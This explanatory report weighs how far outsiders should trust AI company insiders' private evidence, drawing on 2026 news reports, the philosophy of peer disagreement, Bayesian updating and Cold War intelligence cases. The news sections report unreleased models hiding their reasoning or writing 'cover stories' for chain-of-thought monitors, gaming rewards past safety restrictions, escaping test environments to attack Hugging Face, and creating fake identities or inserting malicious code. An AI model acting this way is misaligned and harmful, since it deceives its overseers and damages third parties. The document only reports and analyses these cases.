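# Claims of private evidence by AI company insiders, and how far outsiders should trust them

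## What insiders claim to have seen

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems train, test and use them well before releasing them, and hold some of them back. Their employees therefore see model behaviour and test results that nobody else can examine, and many cite what they have seen when they argue about how dangerous AI is. In this report, insiders are people who have this access or had it in a former job, and outsiders are everyone who has to judge AI risk without it, including academics, officials, journalists and the public.

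On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report that consists largely of such claims. It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe that the companies can release them safely. A company may use an unreleased model internally.

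### What the sources described and what outsiders could inspect

Most of the details the sources gave were about controlling the models. They said rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made the newest models difficult and perhaps impossible to contain in internal tests. Part of the problem is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries things out and is rewarded when it passes a test. A more capable model also finds more ways to get the reward improperly, for instance by getting round a safety restriction. The sources also worried about the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, which safety researchers monitor to catch rule-breaking early. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes omit their reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" that satisfies the monitors.

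The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Mills added the caveat that the internal models do not yet surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

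Readers could inspect much less than this, because the sources were anonymous and Mills printed no transcript, test log or score from the models in question. Mills pointed to mathematics and a break-in as public signs of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's AI, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. Anyone with the skill, or with proof-checking software, can test a proof without trusting the company that produced it, but a proof is evidence only of mathematical strength and has no bearing on whether the same model hides its reasoning from a monitor.

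The break-in is closer to what the sources were worried about. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and that days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. Because Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI explained it, the evidence does not rest on OpenAI's word alone. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, has recorded similar behaviour. It documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most came from one Anthropic model, Mythos 5, and two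 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders thus have good reason to think that capable models sometimes escape their test environments, but they have no comparable record for the models that employees were worrying about in November.

Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's perplexity scores for the first time (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model guesses the next piece of a text, and a lower score means better guesses. The scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Standard perplexity cannot drop below 1, so these figures are presumably logarithmic or otherwise rescaled. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on this score and other measurements, and to exceed them only once they understand their models'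 behaviour better. He did not say what the first limit should be. The scores show outsiders a trend in general ability, but not whether a model with a given score behaves well.

Both companies answered Axios on the record. A spokesperson for OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI had described its precautions six days earlier in a statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarizes the statement as saying that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, and accepts that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still to come, and that Anthropic might hold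 back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. In the remarks Mills printed, neither spokesperson confirmed or denied that staff think the current internal models are unfit for release.

### Observations, capability summaries and forecasts

Reports like this one mix three different kinds of statement. An observation describes what a model did on some occasion, such as writing a misleading chain of thought or reaching a server without permission. A summary of capability describes how strong a model is, either overall or in some field. A forecast or risk judgement is about what will follow, such as whether a release would end badly or when a rival will catch up.

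Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, a model it initially withheld from general release, came with an observation, a capability summary and a forecast. The observation was that the model could find software flaws, including one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. The people who maintain the software can check that claim. The capability summary described the model's general level of skill at such work. The forecast came from Logan Graham of Anthropic, who told Axios that other companies would release models with similar powers within six to 18 months. To make it, Graham had to judge the progress of competitors whose unreleased models Anthropic's staff cannot see. Access to Mythos Preview would have helped him judge how hard such a model is to build, but not how far along those competitors were.

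Private access matters most when insiders report what they have observed. If a model deceived a monitor in an internal test last week, the people who read the log know it, but an outsider could not work it out from public sources, however intelligent or well informed. Some observations come from use rather than planned tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the evaluations before deployment had not caught, and outsiders could not have known this until the company published it. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

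Insiders still have a large advantage over outsiders when they summarize a model's capabilities, but these summaries depend more on judgment. Someone has to choose which tests count, which earlier model to compare with, and how to weigh strength at one task against weakness at another. Two people can look at the same logs and disagree about whether a model is "far more powerful" than the last. In a September 2026 interview, published as Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked the public to "take our word for it" that much more capable models were coming soon. Altman had certainly seen results that the public had not, but the phrase included no test or margin of improvement, so even someone who fully believed him would not know what to expect the models to do.

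A forecast also depends on how training methods will develop, whether safeguards will improve as fast as models do, and how governments will react, none of which a test log can show. Much of the evidence on these matters is public, and some of it does not exist yet. One researcher told Mills that if companies go on to build models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The researcher may well be right, but by Mills's own account no such model exists, so the claim rests on general arguments that outsiders can follow and criticise as well as anyone. The same is true of warnings of human extinction like the one Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

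Inside access can help with forecasting. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of September 2026, Pachocki recalled the night in mid-2023 when the first results of an internal project called RLSlow persuaded him and a colleague that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. They concluded that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetime. Anyone who knew of the results before they were public had an advantage in predicting the next few years of AI. But the results were about one training method at one scale. To get from them to machines smarter than people, Pachocki also had to assume that the improvement would continue far beyond anything yet tried, and an outsider could doubt that assumption without disputing his data.

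Mills's sources had some familiarity with the same internal debates, but they disagreed on whether the control problem has a solution and whether training should stop. If the private evidence had settled those questions, the people who have it would probably agree more.

### How to reason from somebody else's report

Outsiders have only somebody's word about the test results. Philosophers call this testimony, a statement that one person makes and another may accept on the speaker's authority. Probability theory provides the standard way to calculate how testimony should change an opinion, and an everyday case can illustrate it.

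Suppose you work in a windowless room and think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is raining. That figure is your credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A colleague comes in from the street and says it is raining. How sure should you be now?

The answer depends on two probabilities. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that your colleague would tell you it is raining if it is, and a 5 per cent chance that she would say so if it is dry, by mistake or as a joke. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18.

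Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs such updates, is simplest when one writes probabilities as odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20 per cent is odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 18 gives 18 to 4, a probability of 18/22, or about 82 per cent. After hearing one sentence from a colleague, you have gone from thinking rain unlikely to being fairly confident of it.

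The calculation changes if your colleague wants you to stay for a meeting and you think there is a 45 per cent chance that she would claim rain on a dry day to keep you there. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.90 / 0.45, or 2, so the new odds are 2 to 4 and your credence rises only to one third. She may have looked out of the window just as carefully as before and seen the weather clearly, but her report is weaker evidence because you would now hear it quite often even if it were false. If she were equally likely to claim rain in either weather, the ratio would be 1 and her report should not change your credence.

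Your colleague might also tell you that there are puddles on the pavement, that the rain is heavy, and that it will last all evening. Because she has been outside, she is most reliable about the puddles. Your phone's forecast is probably a better guide to the evening than she is, even if she is entirely honest. One speaker's statements can therefore deserve different likelihood ratios, and a listener who trusts them all equally will misjudge some of them.

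### Defer or discount

People who have considered how far to trust insiders' claims tend towards one of two opposed views. Some think outsiders should defer, adopting the insiders' opinion in place of their own judgement of the reasons. Insiders can read everything outsiders can, and they also have the internal results. The two groups are therefore not epistemic peers (people equally familiar with the evidence and equally good at judging it), and on this view the better-informed group's opinion should prevail.

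Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, a commentary on the Axios report, quantified part of the gap between insiders' and outsiders' access to AI. One research run at Anthropic produced 31 million tokens, the pieces of words by which companies measure AI use, in about 36 hours. He estimated that a subscriber using a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million in that time, and from a weaker model. He also argued that staff already work with systems that others may not see for a year or two. The tenfold difference is rough because it compares a company's disclosure with outside estimates of what a subscription buys. But it still indicates that an outsider cannot get the insider's experience by paying for the best public product.

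Supporters of deference can add that companies sometimes act on their warnings even when it costs them money. The podcast host Rob Wiblin called Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos costly because he thought the model could push the company's yearly revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Wiblin's remarks and attacks them.

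That post is typical of the opposite answer, which is to discount a report, or give it less weight because of doubts about its source. Its author suspected that Anthropic had published claims without releasing the model to build excitement about an unfinished product shortly before selling shares to the public, and objected that Wiblin had not explained where his revenue figure came from. People who discount such claims argue that outsiders cannot check them, so an insider who exaggerates is unlikely to be caught, and that the companies have a great deal at stake in what people believe about their models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how, in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing share sales while trying to convince investors that business was sound and governments that the risks were acceptable. In terms of Bayes'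 rule, a discounter holds that the public would hear much the same claims whether or not they were true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Those interests push in a less obvious direction than either camp tends to assume. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about danger, Axios noted, while another found the company's warnings credible. Many of the employees who spoke to Mills were also complaining about their executives, so their statements are hard to treat as company marketing. Readers who defer to the whole Axios report, or discount all of it, treat its account of cover-story reasoning and its advice to stop training new models alike, although insiders may have read the reasoning themselves and can only argue for the advice.

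## Epistemic peers and evidence that only one side has seen

Those who want outsiders to defer to insiders argue that the two groups are not epistemic peers. The idea comes from the epistemology of disagreement, a branch of philosophy that studies what people should believe when they learn that someone else has reached the opposite conclusion. Most of that work is about disagreement between equals, which is the hardest case. If neither person is better placed to answer a question, it is not obvious why either should keep trusting their own answer. An insider who has read an unpublished test log has evidence that an outsider lacks, but how much that matters depends partly on how "peer" is defined.

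### What makes someone a peer

Thomas Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) gives an often-quoted definition of epistemic peers. Two people are peers on a question if and only if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on it, and equal in general intellectual virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Having access to the same evidence doesn't make two people equally familiar with it. If one has studied a file and the other has skimmed it, Kelly regards the careful reader as better placed. But he thought people could count as equals without being exactly equal, because everyday standards for intelligence or thoughtfulness are loose, just as two people can count as the same height if one doesn't measure too finely.

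Conciliationism is the view that disagreement with a peer should move you towards the peer's opinion. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defended a strong form of it, on which you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own. He imagined two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that she was right each time they disagreed, then after enough disagreements she would be almost certain that she was the better judge. Yet she would have learned only that her friend often named a different horse. Elga thought this absurd and concluded that she should consider the two of them equally likely to be right each time. Kelly argued instead that someone who has examined the evidence thoroughly can reasonably keep her view even if a peer rejects it. But he agreed that if you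 are not my peer, because you have all my evidence and more, I should treat your belief as a sign of what the whole body of evidence supports.

Nathan King (2012), in *Disagreement: What's the Problem?*, argued that people rarely meet a true peer on any complicated question. He analysed what he called acknowledged peer disagreement into four conditions:

- Disagreement: one person believes a claim and the other believes that it is false.
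- Same evidence: both have the same evidence relevant to the claim.
- Equal disposition: both are equally good at responding to that evidence as they should.
- Acknowledgement: both have good reason to think that they meet the conditions above.

Suppose an insider has read a log in which an unreleased model wrote a "cover story" for its monitors, as Axios' sources described, and believes that the model deceives people. An outsider who has studied only public models believes that it does not. They meet the disagreement condition if they mean the same thing by "deceives", though King warned that even philosophers trained to spot ambiguities often talk past each other. They fail the same-evidence condition because only the insider has read the log. This does not affect the equal-disposition condition, because reading a log does not make anyone a better reasoner, and the outsider might interpret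 it more carefully than the insider if she had it. They also fail the acknowledgement condition, since both know that they have seen different evidence.

The same-evidence condition often fails even when nobody is withholding anything. King described two metaphysicians, Mike and Keith, who have similar training, have long worked on the same problem, and have discussed it at conferences and by letter. They still don't know all the same arguments. To get a pair with the same evidence, he had to invent two philosophers who read the same books, attend the same conferences and keep matching records of the hours they spend thinking. Even this pair may have different evidence if experiences and intuitions count as well as arguments. The difference in evidence between AI company insiders and outsiders is therefore an extreme case of a common problem.

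### Looser definitions of a peer

Elga defined peers by how likely they are to be right, whatever the reason. You count somebody as a peer on a claim if you think you would both be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. Whitaker (2020), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, calls this kind of definition "top down" and calls definitions like Kelly's, which start from factors such as intelligence and background knowledge, "bottom up".

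On a top-down definition, an insider with an unreleased result can still be an outsider's peer. An insider who has seen more but badly wants a particular answer might be right no more often than an outsider who has seen less and has no preferred answer. Elga's rule for responding to disagreement also covers people who are not peers. Under this rule, you estimate how likely you would be to be right in a disagreement that arose in these circumstances, without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed point. That probability should be your new confidence that you are right.

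The circumstances of a disagreement can include who has read what. Suppose an outsider thinks that people who have read a model's log are right nine times in ten when they disagree with people who haven't about what the model did. She should then treat an insider who has read the log as her superior on that question, and give her own view a probability of 10 per cent if they disagree. Suppose she also thinks that reading logs doesn't help anyone predict how governments will regulate AI, and that insiders and outsiders who disagree about regulation are right equally often. The same insider is then her peer on regulation, and if they disagree about it, she should think each of them equally likely to be right.

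Jennifer Lackey's *A Justificationist View of Disagreement's Epistemic Significance* (2008) requires less equality between peers than Kelly's wording suggests. According to Brian Besong's *Disagreeing with Confidence*, she was interested in ordinary disagreements between people who would have considered each other rough peers until they found that they disagreed. They need not know all the same arguments or have told each other all their reasons, as long as their evidence is roughly symmetrical. If everything even remotely relevant had to be equal, she wrote, peers would start to sound like "epistemic clones". Lackey also allowed people to change their ranking of each other during the dispute. You usually know that you are not exhausted or on medication, but you seldom know this about your opponent. If you also had very good grounds for confidence in your belief, she thought, you may conclude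 that your opponent is probably the one who is mistaken.

Whether an unreleased result upsets a rough symmetry of evidence depends on how much it matters to the question. One more benchmark score in line with 20 public ones would hardly matter. But a single piece of evidence can be decisive, as in King's example of two detectives, Holmes and Mason, who share all their evidence about a murder except for one clue, which only Holmes has and which establishes that the defendant is guilty. A lenient definition would make them peers because their evidence is nearly identical, but Holmes can clearly go on believing that the defendant is guilty when Mason disagrees. King used the case to show that the more a definition allows peers' evidence to differ, the less reason there is to think that a peer's disagreement must always shift your view. A log of a model deceiving its monitors could be a clue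 like Holmes's, and outsiders cannot tell from the number of unreleased results whether they include such a clue.

Two people can also have different but equally good evidence. In *Disagreement: Idealized and Everyday*, Jonathan Matheson borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen in which two people each run a poll on the same question, with equally large and equally representative samples. Their data differ, but neither is better placed to answer the question, and Matheson would let them count as peers. An insider and an outsider could also be peers on a question where long public experience with released models is as informative as a company's internal tests.

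### The argument from unshared evidence

A host of the radio programme Philosophy Talk once asked whether people could insulate their beliefs by ruling that those who disagree are not their peers, and Lackey, the guest, agreed that they could. A gap in evidence makes this easy, and both sides can use it. Insiders can say that outsiders have not seen the results, and outsiders can say that they owe nothing to an opinion whose basis they cannot examine. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

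1. One of us has evidence on this question that the other lacks.
2. Two people are epistemic peers on a question only if they have the same evidence on it.
3. So we are not epistemic peers on this question.
4. Your disagreement gives me a reason to change my mind only if you are my epistemic peer.
5. So your disagreement gives me no reason to change my mind.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the premises, so any fault must lie in steps 1, 2 or 4. Step 1 is often true, but the extra evidence has to bear on the question in dispute. Matheson points out that a physicist knows a great deal that a ten-year-old does not, but may be no better at saying where the nearest Starbucks is. Similarly, an insider with extra evidence about a model's mathematics may be no better than an outsider at judging its honesty.

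Step 2 is true on Kelly's and King's definitions and false on Elga's. Anyone who adopts a strict definition to make step 2 true has to keep it for step 4. If strict peers are as rare as King argued, step 4 would then, strangely, let almost everybody ignore almost everybody else.

The argument fails at step 4. Conciliationists hold that you should move toward another person's view if that person is a peer. It does not follow that you should move only if the person is a peer, as step 4 claims. You should repay money that a friend lent you, but that does not mean you owe nothing to the bank. Someone who is not your peer may be better placed than you are, and then you have more reason to move. Kelly thought any plausible view would accept this, and Matheson says that a better-informed person's conclusion should get more weight than your own. An outsider might reason that the insider is not her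 peer, because he has read the log, and that she can therefore ignore him. But his having read the log is generally a reason to give his view more weight.

However, having more evidence does not always entitle someone to deference. In *Discovering Disagreeing Epistemic Peers and Superiors*, Bryan Frances argues that you can sometimes reasonably keep your confidence when you learn that a recognised superior disagrees. Elga separates deferring to someone's information from deferring to her judgement. For example, a weather forecaster may have all the data but be too drunk to interpret them properly. An unreleased result gives an insider better information, but outsiders need separate reasons to trust the insider's judgement.

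Insiders may also lack some of the evidence that outsiders have. In Kelly's easy case, the better-informed person has all of the other's evidence and more. Insiders can read every public paper on AI risk, but many will not have, and a security engineer at Anthropic may never have opened the studies an academic critic relies on. Each then has evidence the other lacks. Besong adapts a well-known example of this kind of disagreement. Keith sees a man who looks exactly like his student Tom Grabit steal a library book. He shouts Tom's name, and the thief runs. Keith's colleague Terence did not see the theft, but he remembers Tom saying that he would be at a conference thousands of miles away and that he has an identical twin called John. Once Terence tells him this, Keith should be less sure that the thief was Tom. An insider who has read an alarming log would be in Keith's position if an outsider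 knew that the test design tends to produce the same behaviour in harmless models.

Even someone who is worse placed than you in every respect can give you a reason to revise your view. Suppose, as Matheson does, that a room has two reliable thermometers, one slightly better than the other. The better one reads 80 and the other reads 74. Seeing the second reading should make you less confident that the temperature is 80, even though it came from the worse thermometer.

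Elga worked out what to do when the other person's judgement is excellent but she lacks a fact that you have. You have secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain. Your forecaster does not know this and puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent. You should not adopt her figure, but you should not throw it away either, because it reflects everything she knows about pressure, wind and cloud. Your probability should be what hers would be if she knew about the seeding. If P stands for your probabilities, P′ for hers, H for rain and X for your extra information, then

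P(H | her probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

The right-hand side is her probability for rain on the assumption that you have seeded the clouds.

The argument is bad, but its conclusion is sometimes true. Matheson describes someone who has all her opponent's evidence and also knows a fact that destroys the support it gave to his view. She may be able to give his opinion no weight, but that is because this fact undermines his evidence, and many other facts he has not seen would not.

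In most disputes about AI, it is hard to say who is better placed to judge. King thought the widespread problem was this uncertainty rather than disagreement between peers. He suggested that your belief is not rational if you know somebody else believes it is false and you have no reason to think that your overall position makes you more likely to be right. By overall position he meant your evidence, your ability to judge it, and how well you judged it this time. He offered this principle as a plausible starting point for sceptics, and left open how often people are in this situation and what would count as a good enough reason to think yourself better placed.

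This kind of uncertainty can affect even people who are right. King argued that someone with more evidence, better judgement and the correct answer could still lose some of her justification if it was unclear to her that she had these advantages. An outsider who is sure that the companies' internal models are under control does not know whether the withheld results are routine or contain something like Holmes's clue. To keep her confidence, she needs a reason to think that she is more likely to be right than the insiders who disagree, and not having seen their evidence does not give her one. Insiders know what the results are, but they may not know whether those results are typical, or how they compare with what their critics have read.

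### Evidence that nobody can pass on

The test log is withheld evidence, meaning that its holder could share it but does not because of a contract, company policy, commercial interest or caution. Much of the philosophical debate concerns incommunicable evidence, which its holder cannot pass on by describing it. Whitaker uses "private evidence" only for evidence that people cannot share however hard they try, but a log on a company server is also private in the ordinary sense that only one side has it.

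In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* (1996), Peter van Inwagen described a disagreement with David Lewis, a philosopher whose ability he admired enormously. Van Inwagen believed that people cannot have free will if determinism is true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Lewis rejected this belief, though he had understood every argument van Inwagen could offer for it. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he was still justified in his belief because he had some philosophical insight that Lewis lacked. The insight would have to be incommunicable, because he had done everything he could to communicate it.

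He applied the same idea to political beliefs, but he said it was a guess that might be wrong. He said he was confident only that there must be some good answer, since he did not want to end up unable to accept any important philosophical thesis. By 2010 he was also arguing from examples that some evidence is "not exportable", a phrase Whitaker quotes.

Describing an intuition does not transfer it. King imagined a version of Peter and David who know all the same arguments but have opposite intuitions about freedom. If David tells Peter about his intuition, Peter learns something about David and can take it into account, but he does not acquire the intuition.

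The philosopher Earl Conee made two points in reply to van Inwagen's suggestion. Opponents may have an incommunicable insight of their own that favours the other side, and an illusion of insight is often a better explanation of the experience than a real insight. Lewis could have explained the disagreement just as van Inwagen did, with the names swapped. Since their views contradict each other, at least one of the apparent insights would then be an illusion. If people on the wrong side of such disputes have the feeling of insight about as often as people on the right side, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should not change anyone's credence. Whitaker calls a related problem parity. In a long disagreement with a recognised peer, you may realise that things would seem exactly the same to you if the other person were right. He still thinks that the way evidence strikes you can sometimes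 justify keeping your view, depending on how confident you are in that impression, how much the disagreement itself counts as evidence, and how sure you are that your opponent is a peer.

Conee's points are much weaker against a withheld test result. An outsider who doubts that a model wrote a cover story has no competing log from the same test that shows the model reasoning honestly. Both people can agree that the evidence is one-sided, even if they disagree about the model. An illusion is also an unlikely explanation of a file, because colleagues can open it, argue about it and run the test again. A tired researcher might misread the log, or the test might be badly designed, but other people can look for ordinary errors like these.

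Withheld evidence can also become public later, as OpenAI's early RLSlow results and the failures of its long-running model did. But no publication could show in the same way whether van Inwagen had an insight that Lewis lacked.

Kelly observed that philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism do not believe they have a secret master argument that would convert their opponents. Insiders who say that outsiders would agree with them after seeing the unpublished results are claiming to have something close to such an argument. Their claim is a prediction, and it could turn out to be wrong if the results are published.

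Conee's reply applies again when the insider goes from reporting what the log contains to interpreting it. One reader may see a cover story as deliberate deception, another as a sign that the model lost track of its task, and a third as a habit it picked up in training. If an insider says that the log obviously shows a scheming model, the log may be evidence that only one side has. The sense of obviousness is not, because a colleague may find it obvious that the log shows no scheming. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the insider's confidence comes from the log itself and how much from the impression it made.

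### What insiders have that outsiders lack

When insiders say they know something that outsiders do not, they may mean test results, first-hand use of a model, research know-how or their colleagues' opinions. Test results are evidence that a company has withheld but could publish. An outsider who properly studied the scores, transcripts and logs would have the same evidence from those tests as the staff. A single striking transcript would not be enough, because staff also know how many times the testers ran the test, how often the behaviour appeared and what instructions the model had. The company could publish those details too.

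First-hand use produces both kinds of evidence. Someone who has worked with a model for months has records of the sessions, which the company could release. She may also have a practised sense of when the model is about to go wrong. Outsiders who hear her describe this sense learn that she has it but do not acquire it, though they could develop a similar one by using the model themselves. Van Inwagen had no equivalent way to give Lewis his insight. Outsiders would need to use the model a lot, however, and Parekh's comparison suggests that even the best public subscription does not allow enough use.

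Some research know-how is information, such as training recipes, records of failed experiments and estimates of what the next model will cost. Companies withhold this information, and a competent outsider could learn a lot from it. The rest is skill, such as judging from an early graph whether a training method will keep improving. King treats skills like this under the equal-disposition condition. If your caddy is better than you at reading short putts, he is your superior on whether the ball will break to the left, even if you are more intelligent and you are both looking at the same green. Similarly, if a company published every graph it had, outsiders would have the same evidence as its researchers but might still be worse at reading it. Outsiders who lack the skill can still find out who has it by comparing a researcher's past predictions with what happened, if somebody recorded the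 predictions.

Insiders also know what their colleagues think, including colleagues who never speak to journalists. Most of this evidence is withheld but could easily be shared, for example through an anonymous staff survey. A survey would miss the impression someone makes in conversation, which can lead co-workers to take one person's worry more seriously than another's. If the philosopher Richard Feldman is right that evidence of evidence is evidence, an insider can learn something from colleagues' opinions about results she has not read herself. But Matheson notes that an opinion agreeing with an earlier one deserves less weight the less independent it is. Agreement among twenty employees who read the same log and discussed it is much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty who each ran their own test. An insider who reports that everyone in the building is worried may therefore have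 weaker evidence than one who has read a single log closely.

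## Whether insiders may dismiss people who have not seen the evidence

An insider who has read an alarming or reassuring log may lose patience with critics who have not, and may naturally reply, "You would agree with me if you had seen what I have seen." If that is right, the critics are mistaken only because they have not seen the log, and their disagreement gives the insider little reason to reconsider.

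Insiders are sometimes right to dismiss people who have not seen the evidence. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy's team said that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead of the United States in missiles. There was no "missile gap", and Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who advised Kennedy, had begun to learn this from highly classified information. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986), he recalled asking President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to get the campaign a briefing. The administration was reluctant, and Wiesner felt he could not reveal the classified information himself. He tried to talk Kennedy's people out of relying on the missile gap, but it was their most popular theme and they kept using it.

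### What the argument needs

An insider and a critic who have read different things fail King's same-evidence condition for being peers, but the insider's reply is good only if the unseen evidence also bears on the claim in dispute. Wiesner's evidence did, because the campaign was making a claim about missiles and he had information about them. Seeing how well a model programs would not help an insider answer a critic who doubts that monitors would catch a dishonest model.

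The evidence must also be strong enough to outweigh the critic's reasons. Suppose a critic who has studied public models for years gives a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a new model deliberately deceives its monitors. An insider has a log in which the model wrote a misleading chain of thought. A deceptive model would produce a log like this in 60 per cent of such tests, and a harmless one would do so by accident in 10 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is 6. If the critic read the log, her odds would rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent. She would be much more worried, but she would still think deception less likely than not. An insider who started at even odds would reach 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent, from the same log. They would still disagree because they started with different beliefs, even though neither made a mistake in the arithmetic.

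Finally, the insider needs to have judged the evidence well. The ratio of 6 depends on how often harmless models write misleading reasoning in this test, and an outsider may know more about that than he does. If she has found that the test's design leads harmless models to do so half the time, the ratio drops to 0.60 / 0.50, or 1.2, and reading the log would raise her estimate only from 10 per cent to about 12. If the insider ignores her because she hasn't read the log, he will miss the fact he most needs to interpret it.

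Critics occasionally see the evidence. Wiesner and Kistiakowsky described one such case to the journalist Elinor Langer in *Presidential Advisors*, an August 1971 interview that the Harvard Crimson reprinted in January 1972. In the winter of 1965–66, both men were in a small Boston group looking for an acceptable way to end the Vietnam War. The group did not know enough about where the troops and civilians were, so they asked the Pentagon, which sent an official with the data and later paid for a summer study by 47 scientists. The scientists still disagreed with the official view after seeing the evidence. They concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not an effective way to stop munitions reaching the south, and Wiesner thought their study had done a lot to convince the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that some of his intelligence was wrong. These were eminent experts, some of whom had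 advised presidents, so an ordinary critic of the war might have learned less from the same files.

### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

In December 1968 Daniel Ellsberg was advising Henry Kissinger, who was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser, on Vietnam. Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon. He had held several special clearances himself, and he warned Kissinger about how they affect the people who hold them. *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge*, in Mother Jones, reprints the warning from his memoir, *Secrets*.

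Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances higher than top secret. Kissinger would feel exhilarated, then almost at once feel like a fool for having spent years criticising presidents' decisions without knowing this secret information existed. After about two weeks, he would forget that he had ever lacked the information and think everybody else was a fool. It would take him two or three years to notice how much the secret reports left out and how often they were wrong. Ellsberg thought they could mislead a reader as badly as the New York Times could.

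In the meantime, Kissinger would find it very hard to learn from anyone without the clearances. As he listened, he would keep asking himself, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said this exercise was so torturous that people gave it up and stopped listening. Instead, they thought only about what they wanted the other person to believe. They could end up unable to learn from most people in the world, including those with far more experience of the subject.

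The question Ellsberg described is almost the same as the one Elga's secret cloud-seeder has to ask about his forecaster. So on Ellsberg's account, officials at first treated less informed people the right way. They stopped because asking the question about each person was too much work, and dismissing everyone was easier.

Kinsley's *I think we have a very unhappy colleague-on-leave tonight* describes how a group of Harvard professors went to the White House in May 1970 to tell Kissinger that the American invasion of Cambodia was a disastrous mistake. Kissinger listened soberly. But according to Ellsberg, who saw him that August, Kissinger dismissed the professors' criticism with the words "They never had the clearances". This can hardly have been true of Francis Bator, one of the group, who had held part of Kissinger's portfolio under President Johnson.

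The accounts of both conversations come from Ellsberg, who had broken with Kissinger long before publishing them. In 1971 Ellsberg had leaked the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. Kissinger may also have thought little of other professors before he had any clearances. But Ellsberg said he had seen the same change in his superiors, his colleagues and himself, and he had no obvious reason to invent the change in himself.

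### Summaries that hid their own uncertainty

People with access often see less than they think, because much of what reaches them is a summary. In the second part of *Presidential Advisors*, Kistiakowsky said that a president would get a few pages on a subject and the defense secretary about 50. The writers had made many selections and value judgements, and agencies did not like to admit when they were wrong. He said the papers that reached the top bore very little resemblance to the underlying data.

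Wiesner added that these papers did not show the true uncertainty. After he became Kennedy's science adviser, he looked for the sources of some of the government's "hard intelligence," such as the numbers of Soviet missiles, tanks and divisions. Often he found no solid information to support it. He and his colleagues made the analysts throw out data they could not justify, and the estimates changed extensively. Someone with a clearance who read the original summary would have seen a precise figure, with no way to tell that it was poorly supported.

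Wiesner believed that the country would never have worried about a "bomber gap" if sceptics had been able to question the analysts, and Kistiakowsky said the same of the missile gap. The missile gap is therefore an awkward example for insiders, because although secret information could have corrected Kennedy's campaign, the mistake came from secret estimates that outsiders could not question.

As a partial remedy, Ellsberg suggested that Kissinger put the same questions to each agency separately, so that none could present its own view as settled. The answers ran to more than 500 pages, and the agencies disagreed sharply. The optimists' average figures implied that pacifying the parts of South Vietnam outside government control would take 8.3 years, and the pessimists' implied 13.4 years, if pacification happened at all.

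### How far AI companies are similar

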